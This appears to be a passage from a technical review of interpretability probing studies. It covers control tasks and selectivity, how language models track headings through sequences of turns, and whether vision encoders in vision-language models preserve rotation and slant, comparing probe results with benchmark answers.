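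Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an earlier language model, with probes for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. This is a reason to be careful with the higher scores that Yang and colleagues got from neural-network probes.

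Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of a word may be easier to read in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. A heading probe's accuracy across layers could be misleading in the same way if the wording of the latest instruction is easier to read at some layers than at others.

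However, the method would be nearly useless if applied directly to VRUBench. It would assign a random heading to each of the ten possible instructions. Since the hidden states reveal side and angle almost perfectly, a probe could probably learn these ten arbitrary labels easily and do better on the control than on the real headings. The selectivity would then be negative even if the model tracked heading to some extent.

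*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) provides a precedent. It reports probes on the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at many points in their training. Selectivity was negative at every point for two grammatical properties, the depth of a word in the sentence structure and the length of its grammatical link. But it rose steadily during training, so the models were evidently learning something about these properties.

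*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks of this kind may be trivial, because the ideal solution is pure memorisation and a word's label never changes with context. Heading, by contrast, depends entirely on context, because the same 90° right turn can end in any of the four directions. Belinkov also considers it unclear how to extend control tasks from single words to properties of whole sentences.

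A better control would preserve every shortcut the probe might exploit and scramble only the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes such a control for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The mean differences were 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

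In VRUBench, one could shuffle the headings among hidden states with the same turn number and the same latest instruction. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still use the latest turn, but nothing before it. The difference between the real and shuffled scores would measure how much the probe gains from information in the hidden state about earlier turns (or earlier objects).

The probe may also have learned the headings of familiar turn sequences rather than a general code for heading. VRUBench has 19,591 items but only 10 different first turns and 100 different pairs of first and second turns. In a random split, almost every test history of one or two turns would also occur in the training data with other objects. Holding out whole sequences of turns would show which of the two the probe has learned. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) split their data in a similar way in *From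 Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, where they trained probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word. They did without control tasks because no word appeared in both their training and test sets, so memorised words couldn't help.

### Why heading fades after layer 20

Heading may fade at the line breaks from layer 21 on because the model shifts to selecting an answer, as Yang and colleagues propose, or because late layers discard whatever they don't need to predict the next word, "Observation". In support of the first explanation, Yang and colleagues found that the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer are mostly in layers 21 to 28. But the model could be choosing its answer in these layers at the end of the prompt while heading fades at the line breaks for the second reason.

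Probe accuracy also falls in late layers on tasks that aren't spatial. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. In later layers, the information is either lost or no longer linearly separable. Accuracy also depends on which token is probed, as the letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues found. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the letter count exceeded 90% accuracy on individual tokens in the early layers and stayed above 80% at the last token of the word. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, they were consistently below 80%.

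Datta and colleagues also measured how the late layers change the answer by converting the hidden state at each layer into next-word probabilities and tracking the probability of the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the final layer's attention heads took about 9% of the probability away from the correct count, and its feed-forward part took a further 8%. This is direct evidence that late layers can override a correct count, which a falling probe curve at an earlier token does not provide.

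The probe scores for the side and angle of a turn count against the next-word explanation. Side and angle are as irrelevant as heading to predicting "Observation", so if late layers discarded everything they didn't need, these scores should fall too. Instead, they stay above 99% in most layers. The hidden states may encode a copied word strongly and heading only weakly, in which case the same amount of overwriting would hide the heading first.

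The order of the layers fits both accounts. An attention head in layer 21 reads hidden states from layer 20, where heading is easiest to decode. The late heads could therefore read the heading from the line breaks at that point, and no later layer would have to read it there.

Probing the final colon would help distinguish the two explanations. If heading is readable there in the middle layers and is replaced by the answer in the late ones, Yang and colleagues are right about the shift. If heading stays readable at the colon but fades at the line breaks, that fading has more to do with the next word. A second test is to change the format so that the object comes directly after the line break.

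### A running sum or one sum at the end

The heading curve could also understate what the models do. If a model adds up the turns only at the last token, the VRUBench probes read hidden states at the wrong token positions.

Theory shows that a transformer can work out a final heading without keeping a running one. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study systems with a limited number of states, in which each input changes the current state by a fixed rule. A heading restricted to four directions is such a system, and each turn moves it around a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that a network can combine neighbouring inputs in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The intermediate results are then changes of state, such as a total of a quarter turn to the right, rather than states.

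Simple counters that wrap around need even less, because a single attention layer can add up all the inputs at once and the feed-forward part can take the remainder. By this argument, 28 layers are far more than enough for five turns, so the architecture doesn't explain the poor scores.

Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences of 100 inputs for 19 such systems. The best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every system with a finite number of states. For a cycle of four states, a transformer reached 99.9% even when its training data showed only whether the current state was the starting one. But accuracy on a two-state counter fell when the sequences were longer than in training or contained the inputs in different proportions. Liu and colleagues think the network counts the inputs and has learned the remainder only for counts that were common in training.

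A linear heading probe would do badly if the model stored total rotation along a line without subtracting full circles, even if it had added the turns correctly. Totals of −270°, 90° and 450° all mean a heading of 90°, but totals for other headings lie between them. A linear classifier can assign each heading only one unbroken range of totals, so it can't label all three correctly without mislabeling those between them.

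Llama-3.1-8B does something like this with months. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), it answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting the sum into a month. When the experimenters copied the relevant part of the activations at layer 18 into an ordinary addition problem, the model output 14. A regression probe for the total rotation would show whether models treat turns the same way.

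Work on addition also suggests looking at the last token. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) traces how the language model GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both numbers to the last token, where feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then compute the sum. Later layers turn the sum into the answer. A probe at either of the original numbers would not find the sum.

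The way a model tracks a state affects the layers at which that state becomes readable. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, worked out the pattern each method would produce in models that follow a set of objects through repeated rearrangements. If a model updates the state step by step, the states after longer sequences become readable in proportionally deeper layers. If it computes everything in parallel, the states become readable at the same depth regardless of sequence length. If it combines inputs in pairs, each further step of computation doubles the sequence length it can handle.

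Li and colleagues fine-tuned small models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements. Every successful model they analysed either combined inputs in pairs or first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, then worked out the rest by combining inputs in pairs. They found no evidence of step-by-step updating. In VRUBench, the same comparison requires a separate layer profile for each turn, because the pooled curve can't show when each heading becomes readable. With pairwise combination, the second heading would become readable after one round, the third and fourth after two, and the fifth after three.

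Li and colleagues trained their models to give the state after every input, and they leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues tested pretrained models on such descriptions, using their texts about boxes, and got a different result. At the last token of the prompt, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes for the location of every object were less than 30% accurate (chance is about 12%). Probes also failed to decode the intermediate contents of a box from the earlier instructions. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once it reaches the question, rather than updating a representation of the boxes as it reads.

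If models treat turns like boxes, heading probes at the line breaks should be weak. However, a VRUBench prompt explains the task at the start and has the same format after every turn, so a running heading would help a model predict each next object, whereas the question about a box comes only at the end. The model might still not compute each heading until the colon before the object, one or two tokens after the line break.

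A hidden sum at the last token can't be working very well, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets fewer than half of the items right in the direct setting. *WMIP* (2026) reports similar difficulties with other kinds of updates. Without written steps, all 18 models tested were less accurate than on single-step arithmetic, and their accuracy fell as updates accumulated. A sum in the wrong place doesn't easily explain the null result of An and colleagues either, because their models also failed to answer better than chance. Scoring a probe at the final colon separately for correct and incorrect answers would show whether the models fail to compute the final heading or fail to use it.

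### Does training on images help?

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on images helps models track turns described in text. They base this on comparisons of the models' answers and of probes of their hidden states. For the answers, the best evidence comes from text-only and vision-language models of the same generation and size. The table gives the percentage of VRUBench questions that each model in these pairs answered correctly.

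| Generation and size | Setting | Text-only | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Direct | 41.9 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Direct | 72.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Direct | 33.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Direct | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3, 32B | Direct | 53.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Reasoning | 44.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Reasoning | 52.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3, 32B | Reasoning | 58.0 | 96.6 |

The vision-language model is ahead in six of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin, but its advantage is not consistent, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way. The text-only Qwen2.5-32B scores 13 points higher than its vision-language counterpart overall and leads at every number of turns, from 88.6% against 68.1% with two turns to 62.3% against 54.3% with five. At 7B, the text-only model is also ahead on two-turn items (58.0% against 53.3%) but behind on longer ones.

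Even the pairs that favour vision-language models don't isolate the effect of images. Building a vision-language model also involves more training on text, and often different fine-tuning. The models may also differ in how readily they answer "unknown", which alone can change a score by many points. Isolating the effect of images would require training two copies of a language model on the same additional text, only one of them with images, and comparing how often each correctly names an object and how often each correctly answers "unknown".

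The comparison of probes is even weaker. Yang and colleagues mainly contrast Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LLaMA2-7B-chat, an older model from another company that would have scored higher on the benchmark by always answering "unknown". The models differ in far more than their exposure to images, and two models are too few to support the claim that better encoding of heading correlates with better answers.

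Qwen2.5-7B is a much better match for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Yang and colleagues probed it too and describe the results as consistent, but they don't report the numerical difference between the two models. Probing the 32B pair, which they didn't do, would be the most informative. If heading were easier to read from the vision-language model's hidden states even though it answers worse, training on images might improve the encoding of heading without improving how the model uses it. If heading were easier to read from the text-only model, only the other pairs would support the claim that visual training helps.

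## Rotation in vision encoders

A vision-language model can judge rotation from a picture only if its vision encoder preserves the angle, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Many vision-language models use the CLIP encoder or a close relative such as SigLIP. Engineers train these encoders on captioned pictures so that each picture's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The caption "a dog on a beach" fits a photograph just as well when it is tilted by 40°, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve the angle. Gopinath and colleagues attribute this explanation for poor answers about orientation to two earlier groups, led by Tong and Nichols.

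The argument isn't conclusive. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* that some captions mention orientation or viewpoint, which would reward an encoder for preserving them.

### Scores on rotated photographs

The poor answers are easy to reproduce. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify how far a photograph had been rotated counter-clockwise, with 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° as the choices. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 50 of the harder photographs when models were not asked to write out their reasoning. Guessing would give 25%.

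| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |

Upright pictures are easy for the models, and most of the larger ones recognise most upside-down pictures, but quarter turns are harder. In three runs over the full set of 300 photographs, GPT-4o answered "270°" for 459 of 900 pictures turned by 90°, and "90°" for 424 of 900 turned by 270°. When Niu and colleagues asked only whether a picture had turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose counter-clockwise for 270 of the 300 counter-clockwise pictures and for 277 of the 300 clockwise ones.

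Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs. Accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but accuracy on the two quarter turns swung back and forth, one improving whenever the other got worse. They suspect a limit in the encoder, but the same pattern might appear if the language model couldn't connect the encoder's output with the right answer.

Newer models do better on the easier task in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, which is to judge whether rotating one picture could produce another. GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time on photographs and 75.6% on handwritten characters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.72% on the characters because it answered "no" to almost every pair, accepting only 2% of the true rotations. The false pairs show two different characters, so a model could get every pair right by recognising the characters and ignoring their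 rotation. Even a high score therefore doesn't show that the encoder has kept the angle.

### Reading the angle with a linear probe

Gopinath and colleagues tested the encoders of four models directly. For LLaVA-OneVision, which uses the SigLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they rotated each of six photographs in 1° steps and cropped the results so that blank corners couldn't reveal the angle. In three more sets, they rotated only an object within the picture, such as a koala on a beach. Each of the nine sets contains 180 pictures, and the models received each picture together with the unrotated original.

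LLaVA 1.5 and LLaVA 1.6, which use CLIP, accept one picture at a time. For these models, Gopinath and colleagues placed a round patch showing a dog, a lizard or a train on an unrelated background and rotated only the patch. They used 360 angles and three patch sizes, and faded the edge of the patch into the background to avoid a visible seam.

They then joined all the encoder's vectors for each example into a single vector. Within each set, they trained ridge regressors to predict the sine and cosine on 80% of the examples and tested them on the other 20%. The table gives the mean error for the easiest and hardest sets.

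| Model | Encoder | What turns | Easiest set | Hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | SigLIP | Whole picture | 0.44° | 2.31° |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen's own | Whole picture | 1.30° | 2.85° |
| LLaVA 1.5 | CLIP | Patch | 0.67° | 2.08° |
| LLaVA 1.6 | CLIP | Patch | 0.42° | 0.87° |

For the koala, the mean error was 0.36° with LLaVA-OneVision and 1.01° with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The worst single prediction for a whole picture was off by 10°. The models' own answers were far worse. For the 180 rotated versions of one photograph of a dog, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90°" 149 times and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 142 times.

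### Interpolating between angles of one picture

These errors are less impressive than they look, because the design makes small errors easy to get. The encoder output for one LLaVA-OneVision example has 4 × 729 × 1,152 numbers, or about 3.4 million, and each training set has only 144 examples. With so many more inputs than examples, a linear regression can fit even random labels, so only the errors on test examples are informative.

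Here the test examples are nearly copies of the training examples. With a random 80:20 split of angles 1° apart, about 96% of the test pictures have a neighbour in the training set that differs by only 1°. A program that copied the angle of the most similar training picture would be off by about 1° on average, much like the probes, if that picture were always the nearest in angle. It would need no general code for rotation.

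Ridge regression can work in a similar way. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the test example's similarities to the training examples, measured by the inner products of their vectors. To interpolate well, it mainly needs these similarities to change smoothly with the angle. Similarities between the raw pixels of a photograph at different angles probably do this too, at least over a few degrees. Gopinath and colleagues did not run the regression on raw pixels or test it on a photograph that was missing from the training data. The low errors therefore don't show that the encoder has extracted the angle.

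Their own finding that errors shrank slightly as the patch became smaller supports this reading. With a dog patch 18 pixels wide on a background 500 pixels wide, the probe on LLaVA 1.5 was off by 0.67° on average. A person would find such a small patch harder to judge, but the regression can work as long as the patch changes the vector in a regular way while everything else stays fixed.

In the supplement, Gopinath and colleagues trained probes on pictures in which only the central patch turned, then tested them on pictures in which the patch and background turned together. The mean error rose to between 78° and 97°, compared with 90° for random guessing over a full circle. When the backgrounds also turned in the training pictures, probes trained on a grid or a chessboard transferred to striped backgrounds with errors of 1.3° to 3.9°. However, the large central patch showed the same animal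 or train throughout.

The study rules out the strictest version of the hypothesis, that the encoder has learned to ignore rotation completely. Such an encoder would produce the same vector for every angle, and no probe could have succeeded. Instead, differences of a degree or two are still present in the encoder's output. These differences are not enough for a language model to answer questions about new pictures. It also needs a pattern that means "tilted by 40°" whatever the picture shows.

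### Is the angle too spread out to use?

Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the models fail because the angle is spread over too many values. To measure this, they took the encoder output for a picture at 9° and copied more and more of its values into the outputs for other angles, until the probe predicted 9° for those too. This took at least 540,000 values for LLaVA-OneVision and 128,000 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only about 20,000 for LLaVA 1.5 and 16,000 for LLaVA 1.6. They needed the fewest values when they copied those with the largest probe weights first, and the most when they chose values at random.

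The experiment's result depends on the probe at least as much as on the encoder. When thousands of inputs carry the same information, ridge regression gives each of them a small weight. Many values then have to change to alter the prediction, even if changing a handful would be enough with a different probe. A probe restricted to a few inputs would be a fairer test of the encoder.

The spread of the rotation code over many positions is also unlikely to be what keeps a language model from reading it. The probes in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* identify the angle well even from a single pooled vector for each picture, which for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the average over all image tokens.

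### Probes on unseen pictures

The same probes also provide the test that Gopinath and colleagues left out. They receive the pooled vectors of a handwritten character and its rotated copy, and choose among nine angles from 10° to 90°. The characters come from 50 scripts, and the test uses only scripts that are absent from the training data, so finding a similar training image helps much less.

Accuracy was 83.1% for CLIP, 78.3% for SigLIP and 93.3% for DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder scored 83.3%, and chance is 11.1%. So caption-trained encoders carry information about in-plane rotation that generalises to new shapes, which is much better evidence against the hypothesis than an error of 1° on a familiar photograph. DINOv2's lead of about ten points suggests that training on captions may still reduce this information, although the encoders differ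 in other ways too.

Accuracy varies with the angle. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder, it is 94.3% at 10°, falls to 64.1% at 50° and rises to 99.8% at 90°. This is partly because the angles at the two ends of the range have only one neighbour to be confused with. A 90° turn also maps the pixel grid onto itself, while the other angles require blending neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image slightly. A probe could therefore use the lack of blur to pick out 90°.

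Wang and colleagues, who also test on unseen objects, decode azimuth rotation from photographs above chance at every encoder layer. Photographs are much more complex than characters on a white background.

### Where in the encoder the angle is easiest to read

Vision-language models usually feed the language model the output of the vision encoder's last layer or one close to it. Two studies suggest that geometric information is easier to read from earlier layers.

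In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) studied slant, the angle by which a surface leans away from facing the viewer. Their pictures show two flat, polka-dotted surfaces that meet in a convex fold (a ridge) or a concave one (a valley). The pictures have no shading or outline, so the distortion of the dots is the only clue. The researchers averaged the patch vectors at each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder and fitted ridge regressions on 2,000 pictures, then tested them on 400 others with new random dots.

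The study distinguishes two kinds of slant. Optical slant follows directly from how the dots shrink and flatten across the picture. Physical slant is the true angle of the surface, and it also depends on the camera's field of view and on the fold:

physical slant = optical slant − *s* × field of view / 4,

where *s* is +1 for a convex fold and −1 for a concave one.

The probes found almost nothing before the first layer. After it, they predicted optical slant with an *R*² of 0.992, and the score stayed at about that level through the rest of the encoder. The other properties became readable in later layers.

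| Position in the encoder | Physical slant (*R*²) | Field of view (*R*²) | Convex or concave (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.33 | 0.47 | 69% |
| Best layer (around 17 to 19 of 32) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Last layer | 0.77 | 0.84 | 96% |
| After the merger | 0.83 | 0.88 | 96% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar curves for three other models, with physical slant peaking at 60% to 80% of the network's depth. They think the last layers reorganise the features for use with language and lose some of the geometry. They also measured a baseline before the first layer, which Gopinath and colleagues did not. It shows that averaged patches do not reveal the slant until the network has processed them.

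The scores for physical slant need careful interpretation. In their example labels, Zhang and colleagues give concave folds negative slants, and the probe's mean error of 14.5° fits only such a signed scale. The target is then *s* × optical slant − field of view / 4, which, like heading, contains the product of a sign and an angle. Given the study's values of slant and field of view, a predictor that didn't use this product, only the type of fold (convex or concave), would reach an *R*² of about 0.93 and a mean error of about 10°. The best layers of the four models scored between 0.88 and 0.94. The rise in the scores for physical slant over the layers may therefore mostly reflect how readable the type of fold becomes, and it isn't good evidence that the encoder combines the sign and the angle. The evidence for a graded angle in the encoder comes from optical slant, where the probes' scores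 leave little doubt.

The models' answers barely reflect the slant or the type of fold. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The models' slant estimates clustered on a few values (Gemini gave −45° for 301 of the 400 pictures) and explained at most 16% of the variation in slant. The models were also near chance at telling convex folds from concave ones. In open models such as LLaVA 1.5, the encoder can't be the cause of these fold errors, because the type of fold can be decoded from it with up to 99% accuracy.

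### Rotated or mirrored?

Mason and colleagues found a similar decline towards the last layers with a mental rotation task from psychology. In Shepard and Metzler's classic experiment, people see two drawings of an object made of cubes and decide whether the second shows the same object from another angle or its mirror image. Mason and colleagues generated 20,000 such pairs for each of several kinds of picture, including block figures, rotated strings of letters and tables with fruit on them. They averaged the patch vectors at every layer of four families of vision transformers: a supervised image classifier, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. A small neural network then compared the two averaged vectors of each pair.

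In most networks, accuracy plateaued in the middle layers and declined towards the end. With letters, only CLIP and DINOv3 still did well in the final layers. With block figures seen from the same height, all the networks had some success at some layer. When the height could change too, every network failed except the largest DINOv3, which succeeded only around layers 18 and 19. The supervised classifier was generally the weakest. Mason and colleagues suggest that its training rewards it for ignoring pose.

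This test measures whether the representation separates an object from its mirror image when the viewpoint varies, whereas the slant probes estimate an angle. The comparison network is also nonlinear, so it may compute part of the answer itself. More direct evidence about angles comes from a single block figure that Mason and colleagues rotated through a full circle. In the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 networks, the vectors' two main dimensions formed a smooth ring ordered by angle at layer 16, but not at layer 3.

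The two studies got different results for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. In the mental rotation task, the masked autoencoder failed at every layer. In the slant study, probes on a network of this kind predicted optical slant with an *R*² of 0.997. These results are compatible, because estimating a surface's slant from dots does not require telling an object from its mirror image. Success on one geometric task is therefore a poor guide to success on another.

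### Telling a left turn from a right turn

Most of these probes can't show whether a vision encoder distinguishes the 90° and 270° turns in *RotBench*. The two results differ by 180°, and some features respond identically to both. For example, a feature that responds only to the direction of stripes can't distinguish them, because stripes have the same direction after a 180° turn.

Bauer, Yizhar and Spitzer (2025), in *Orientation Bias and Abstraction in Working Memory*, looked for this pattern in six convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They used objects at many orientations and measured how similar the activations were for each pair of orientations, without training probes. They then compared the results with two templates. In one, an object and its upside-down version count as equal, and in the other, they are as different as possible.

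The early and middle layers matched the 180° template. The deepest layers alone matched the 360° template, but only weakly and only when the comparison involved a single object. Between different objects, Bauer and colleagues found no significant 360° code and a much weaker 180° code. People in the same study reproduced orientations over the full circle regardless of the object. As far as is publicly known, no model in *RotBench* uses any of the eight networks as its encoder, but the result shows how a network can represent tilt and still confuse opposite directions.

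A related weakness appears in the encoders of small vision-language models. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to produce street scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is moving left or right. They probed every layer of five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions, and tested on a simulated town that was not in the training data. Linear probes could not reliably detect the direction from an average of all the patches in an image. They did better when given separate averages for the left and right parts of the image, especially for nearby objects, but the direction became harder to detect as the objects got farther away.

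A bicycle facing left has the same parts as one facing right, in the opposite order, and averaging the patches loses that order. Tilting a handwritten character changes the direction of every stroke, so the tilt is still detectable after averaging. The language model receives the patches separately and could in principle use their order, but it would have to compare several patches to do so.

The probes on rotated pictures mostly did not have to distinguish rotations of a new picture that differ by half a turn. Gopinath and colleagues used 180 versions of each photograph at 1° steps, which span only half a circle, so no two versions differ by half a turn. The patches for LLaVA 1.5 and LLaVA 1.6 were rotated through the full circle, but the probes had been trained on the same patches at neighbouring angles. The handwritten characters were rotated by no more than 90°. The encoders may therefore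 preserve the amount of tilt in new pictures but make its direction much harder to read, which would fit the confusion between 90° and 270°. Training a probe on some photographs at the four angles of *RotBench* and testing it on other photographs at the same angles would settle this for any encoder whose weights are public.

GPT-5 was considerably better at choosing between clockwise and counter-clockwise than at choosing among all four angles, because it often mistook a picture lying on its side for one that was upright or upside down. Trouble with the direction of the turn therefore can't fully explain its errors.

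## What happens to visual rotation between the encoder and the answer

A vision encoder can preserve an angle that the model's answer doesn't reflect. To find out where the angle gets lost, researchers probe one model at several points and compare the results with its answers. Wang and colleagues did this most thoroughly for rotation, with the benchmark OR-Bench. Their turntable photographs show each product from 72 positions, 5° apart. They removed objects that look the same from every side, such as round vases, which left 73 objects and 2,109 questions. The questions use nine rotations: 0°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 90°, 120°, 135°, 150° and 180°.

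Five of the eight tasks show two photographs of an object. In three of these, the model has to say whether the object rotated, whether the rotation was small (under 60°), medium (60° to 120°) or large, or how the rotation compares with 90°. In the other two, it has to give the exact angle, either by choosing from nine options or by writing a number. The remaining three tasks use four or five photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 12 models and for five people who answered a sample of the questions.

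| Task | Chance | People | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or not | 50.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 99.2 |
| Small, medium or large | 33.3 | 88.9 | 53.1 | 40.7 | 41.6 | 32.1 |
| Below, equal to or above 90° | 33.3 | 93.3 | 40.3 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Exact angle, nine options | 11.1 | 56.5 | 34.6 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Exact angle, free number | 11.1 | 56.5 | 39.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
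| Find a named view (e.g. left side) | 33.3 | 100.0 | 75.9 | 65.3 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Larger of two rotations | 33.3 | 72.1 | 56.4 | 48.6 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| View after a described rotation | 25.0 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 | 36.5 |

The high scores on the first task are weak evidence that models can detect rotation, because when the correct answer is "not rotated", both pictures are the same photograph and a model only has to detect that they are identical. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the newest model in the comparison, and the results may not hold for its successors.

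### Answers of 0°, 90° and 180°

In the exact-angle tasks, all nine angles are correct equally often, so a perfect model would answer 0°, 90° or 180° a third of the time. Given nine options, Qwen3-VL-8B gave one of these three answers for 91.8% of the pairs, InternVL3.5-8B for 98.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 99.6%. Wang and colleagues call this canonical-angle collapse. The rate was 68.9% for GPT-5.4, 82.0% for GPT-4o and 98.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

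Without pictures, the three open models still chose one of the three angles 97.5% to 100% of the time, so the preference must come from the language side, perhaps because right angles and half turns are so common in text. Adding pictures changed 37% of the answers and raised accuracy from 11.1% to between 22.2% and 24.7%, but nearly all of this improvement came from pairs with no rotation, which the models always recognised. They answered "90°" for 67% to 75% of all pairs and were right in 12.9% of those cases, barely more often than chance.

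A model that recognised identical pictures and answered "90°" to everything else would be right for two of the nine angles, or 22.2% of the pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B scored exactly 22.2%, as did GPT-4o-mini and the older InternVL3-8B. A model that rounded to the nearest of 0°, 90° and 180° would give different answers, such as "0°" for a rotation of 30° and "180°" for one of 150°. People were right only 56.5% of the time, but they typically confused neighbouring angles such as 30° and 45°.

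### Probes in the encoder and just before the answer

To find out whether the open models encode more than their answers show, Wang and colleagues probed them at two stages. In the vision encoder, which processes the two photographs separately, they averaged each photograph's patch vectors and took the absolute difference between the averages. A linear classifier predicted the rotation from this difference. They did this at layers 8 and 16 and at the last encoder layer.

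They also probed the state from which the language model computes its answer, which is its final hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probe and the model's own readout are both weighted sums of the numbers in that state, so they can be compared unusually directly.

Because the tasks have two, three or nine classes, raw accuracies are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues first compute balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions within each class, averaged over the classes. For *K* classes, they then rescale it:

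adjusted balanced accuracy = 100 × (balanced accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*).

Guessing scores 0, a perfect probe scores 100, and a probe that does worse than guessing scores below 0. For example, with three classes, a probe that gets half the examples of each class right scores 25. The table gives the range over the three models.

| Task | Probe in the encoder (mean of three layers) | Probe on the final hidden state | Lead of the final probe over the model's answers |
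|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or not | 98.0 to 98.6 | 100 | 0.8 to 28 |
| Small, medium or large | 28.0 to 30.2 | 15.4 to 31.5 | 17.3 to 19.2 |
| Exact angle | 15.0 to 20.1 | 13.0 to 15.7 | 0.4 to 1.4 |

(The leads in the first row follow from the accuracies in the previous table. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a large one.)

As a control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the training labels for the task with three size classes and repeated the probe at encoder layer 8. The scores fell from 35.8, 28.4 and 38.9 to −6.2, −4.3 and −3.8, so the probe can't succeed by fitting noise. The control doesn't show whether the probe, when trained on correct labels, picks up the angle or something simpler that correlates with it.

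Wang and colleagues conclude that the models encode the rough size of a rotation but underuse it, and that they hardly encode the exact angle. The first conclusion depends partly on how the probes were trained, because they were trained on labelled OR-Bench pairs, while the models had no examples. When Wang and colleagues trained the probes on 972 pairs from another turntable collection instead, the probes still beat the models' answers, but the margin varied a lot between models and tasks. It was 11.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 22.8 for InternVL3.5-8B and only 3.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the comparison with 90°, where the models answered almost at chance, the margins were 26.5, 8.0 and 14.8 points respectively.

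### How far identical photographs can carry a probe

The pairs with no rotation inflate these scores. In the encoder, two copies of the same photograph produce the same vectors, so their difference is zero and a probe can identify them without any information about angles. In the exact-angle task, a probe that identified these pairs and chose at random among the other eight angles would score 12.5. The probes on the final hidden state scored 13.0 to 15.7, which is almost no evidence that this state distinguishes one non-zero angle from another.

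When classifying rotations as small, medium or large, a probe can also score up to 16.7 points by recognizing identical pairs, which count as small, and giving one fixed answer for the rest. The encoder probes and the final probes for the two Qwen models score clearly higher than this, but the final probe for InternVL3.5-8B scores only 15.4. That probe still beats the model's own answers, which scored −1.9, but the gap might only mean that InternVL3.5-8B fails to classify "no rotation" as small. Scoring the probes without the identical pairs would remove the problem.

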